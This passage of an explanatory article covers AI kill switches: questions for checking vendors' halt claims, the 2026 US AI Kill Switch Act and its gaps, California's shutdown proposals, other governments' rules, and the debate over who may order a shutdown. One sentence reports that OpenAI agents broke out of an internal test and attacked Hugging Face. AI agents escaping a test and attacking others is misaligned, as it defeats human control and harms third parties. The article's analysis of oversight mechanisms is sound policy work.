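| "Fail-safe" | Which failures have you tested, and what happens to systems that depend on the machine? |
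| "Formally verified" | Which properties did you prove, under which assumptions, and for which version? |
| "SIL 3 certified" | Does the certificate cover everything from the button to the power cut, or only one component? |
| "Dual-channel" | Can either channel stop the machine without the other? |
| "Independently tested" | Who chose and paid the testers, and where is their report? |
| "Kill switch" | Does it stop a chip, a server, a customer's account or every copy of the model? |

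A vendor may have good reasons to keep some details secret, and can share those under a confidentiality agreement. But disclosing the adversary the halt is meant to resist, the stopping time and the assumptions wouldn't help an attacker much. If a vendor won't state them, the buyer should assume that the claim covers only accidents and ordinary users.

### What lawmakers proposed in 2026

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). PolicyRisk's bill tracker entry, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists it as in committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Feldgoise and colleagues also link to a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a House bill from Representative Kean.

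The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Secretary of Homeland Security require large AI companies to be able to stop running a model, end all access to it, suspend particular users or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The Secretary could order any of these steps after a serious incident. A company could appeal but would have to obey in the meantime.

The bill doesn't require a hardware halt. A power cut could help stop a model, but suspending one customer's access takes software. The bill also requires the company to preserve the model's weights and operating records after an order. A sudden power cut would destroy any records still in the server's memory, so a server with a red button should continually copy its records to another machine.

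The bill also doesn't require a test before an emergency. After an order, the company confirms that it has complied, and the Secretary checks through an audit, an inspection or the company's data. The government might therefore not learn that a switch doesn't work until an emergency. Fines for violating the emergency provisions could reach $20 million a day, but a technical defect wouldn't count as a violation if the company fixed it within 30 days of discovering it, and a company that doesn't test its switch may never discover a defect. The Secretary would also have to publish voluntary shutdown standards, which could fill this gap by including regular tests.

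Another gap in the definitions is that the emergency powers don't apply to incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in an internal test when they broke out, so lawyers could argue over whether the bill would have covered that attack.

California has gone further towards requiring tests. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that included a proposal for a kill switch (Wright, *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation*, 2026). The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). It didn't itself make companies build a switch, but it led to recommendations from state officials and a panel of four experts, whom Newsom named in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his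 AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026).

Recommendations released on November 18 would require companies to have "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost reports that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down. This would require a test, but the published summary doesn't specify a stopping time or a hardware mechanism. The recommendations aren't law. Legislators could propose new bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

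Other governments have done little more. The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch, as Hale reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026). Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or something similar, but rarely specifies who may press it and when.

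Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. This figure is rough because two language models classified the incidents, and public reports may not mention every stop. Where someone could have stopped an agent or prevented physical harm but didn't, the missing element was usually technical. For harms such as misinformation or financial loss, it was more often legal authority. Better hardware would therefore help most with agents and systems that can cause physical harm, and much less with these other harms.

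Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. A good claim about a halt specifies what it shuts off, but no acceptance test can determine who should trigger it or when. For one server, the rule can simply be that anyone in the room may press the button, because a mistake only loses some work. Mistakenly shutting down a model that hospitals and power companies use could kill people, so the law has to specify who can order a shutdown, and on what evidence, before anyone connects the switch.
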